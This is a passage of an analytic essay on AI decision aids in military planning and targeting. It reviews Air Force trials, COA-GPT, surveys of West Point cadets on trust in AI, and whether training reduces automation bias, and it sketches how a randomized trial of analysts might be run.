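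In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the participants are also the "expert evaluators". They know the work, but they helped to design the tools and so are not the most detached judges of them. The U.S. Department of War says that specialists from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2, which is a better basis for judging the tools. Those specialists still belong to the service running the trials, and most of the published figures come from its press releases and officials. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that, according to Ohlund, analysis of the MASH data was still under way.

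In another DASH in the summer of 2026, software scored each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or errors. Ohlund said future trials would set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would test judgement better than matching weapons to targets does, but would be much harder to score.

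In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory presented similar software, COA-GPT, which uses a large language model to draft courses of action. A commander describes the mission in words and images, receives several plans within seconds, and can ask for changes before approving one. The researchers tested the plans in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, where they did better than software that had learned by trial and error. The scores show how well the plans worked under the game's rules, but not whether a commander choosing among several polished plans would notice that all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption.

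### What officers say they trust

Surveys can reach more officers than trials can, but they record only attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, and Robert Sparrow studied cadets' views of AI in war in 2024. In 2025, Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment within the US military. Respondents compared imaginary systems that differed in several features at once, which let him work out how much each feature mattered to them. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how armed forces should use and oversee it.

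The West Point cadets gave similar answers. Cadets who agreed that AI has many beneficial applications outnumbered those who disagreed by about 88 percentage points, compared with 73 points among the public. But slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned clearly towards agreement. The cadets were more worried than the public about AI's dangers but less inclined to call it sinister.

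These attitudes did not explain their behaviour. Once the researchers accounted for whether a participant was a cadet, neither trust in AI nor background in AI helped predict who would follow bad advice. An officer's stated belief in human oversight may therefore be a poor guide to what that officer will do when many targets are waiting and a commander wants quick decisions.

Expert ratings have a related weakness. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), a small panel of Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated three language models' answers to five questions about tactics, all drawn from one chapter of one manual. Average scores were between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. The pilots could judge the answers because they already knew the material, but a less experienced user might find a wrong answer as convincing as a correct one.

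Pilots sometimes trust AI too little. The War Zone mentions an earlier US test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. The account doesn't establish whether he was wrong. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents. But making people comfortable is the wrong goal if they become more willing to accept advice without getting better at recognising when it is bad.

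### Does training reduce over-reliance?

The West Point results are consistent with training helping people resist bad advice. All cadets learn about military technology and working with AI, and they followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education may be the reason but say that they cannot prove it. They had no group of cadets without the training, and West Point selects its students. Participants with more background in AI were also no better at resisting bad advice, although one might expect them to be if AI lessons were the main cause. The cause could instead be general military training, greater effort or the kind of person who applies to West Point.

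A little training might even do harm. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than those with almost none. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not teach anyone, so this finding does not prove that a short course would make soldiers rely on AI more. But it is a reason to test what soldiers do after a course as well as what they remember from it.

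The content of training probably matters more than the number of hours. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective measures made users engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. They also cite evidence that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Exercises with occasional planted errors would give reviewers a reason to keep checking. Hawley wanted something similar for Patriot crews, who needed experience of when not to trust their system.

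Explanations are a less certain remedy. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from having an AI explain its advice. In 2026 they found that AI help improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation, but they did not find that explanations brought the human-AI pair closer to outperforming the better of the two working alone. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

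Training also cannot help if the process leaves no time to apply it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) studies accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences, and recommends changes to design and procedures as well as training. If an army's procedures require reviewers to accept a system's output, the bias comes from those procedures, because a reviewer who accepts the output is following orders.

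An armed force could settle much of this with a fairly small trial. It would randomly assign analysts to receive the training or not, then have both groups review proposed targets, including some known errors, at a wartime pace. Suppose untrained analysts accept 18 percent of the bad proposals, as the public did with bad advice, and training halves that rate. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 225 decisions on bad proposals in each group, and somewhat more because the same person's decisions tend to be similar. If each analyst reviewed ten bad proposals mixed in with good ones, 40 or 50 analysts per group might be enough. The organisers would also have to count how many good proposals each group rejected, because otherwise training that only made analysts reject more proposals, good and bad alike, would look like a success.
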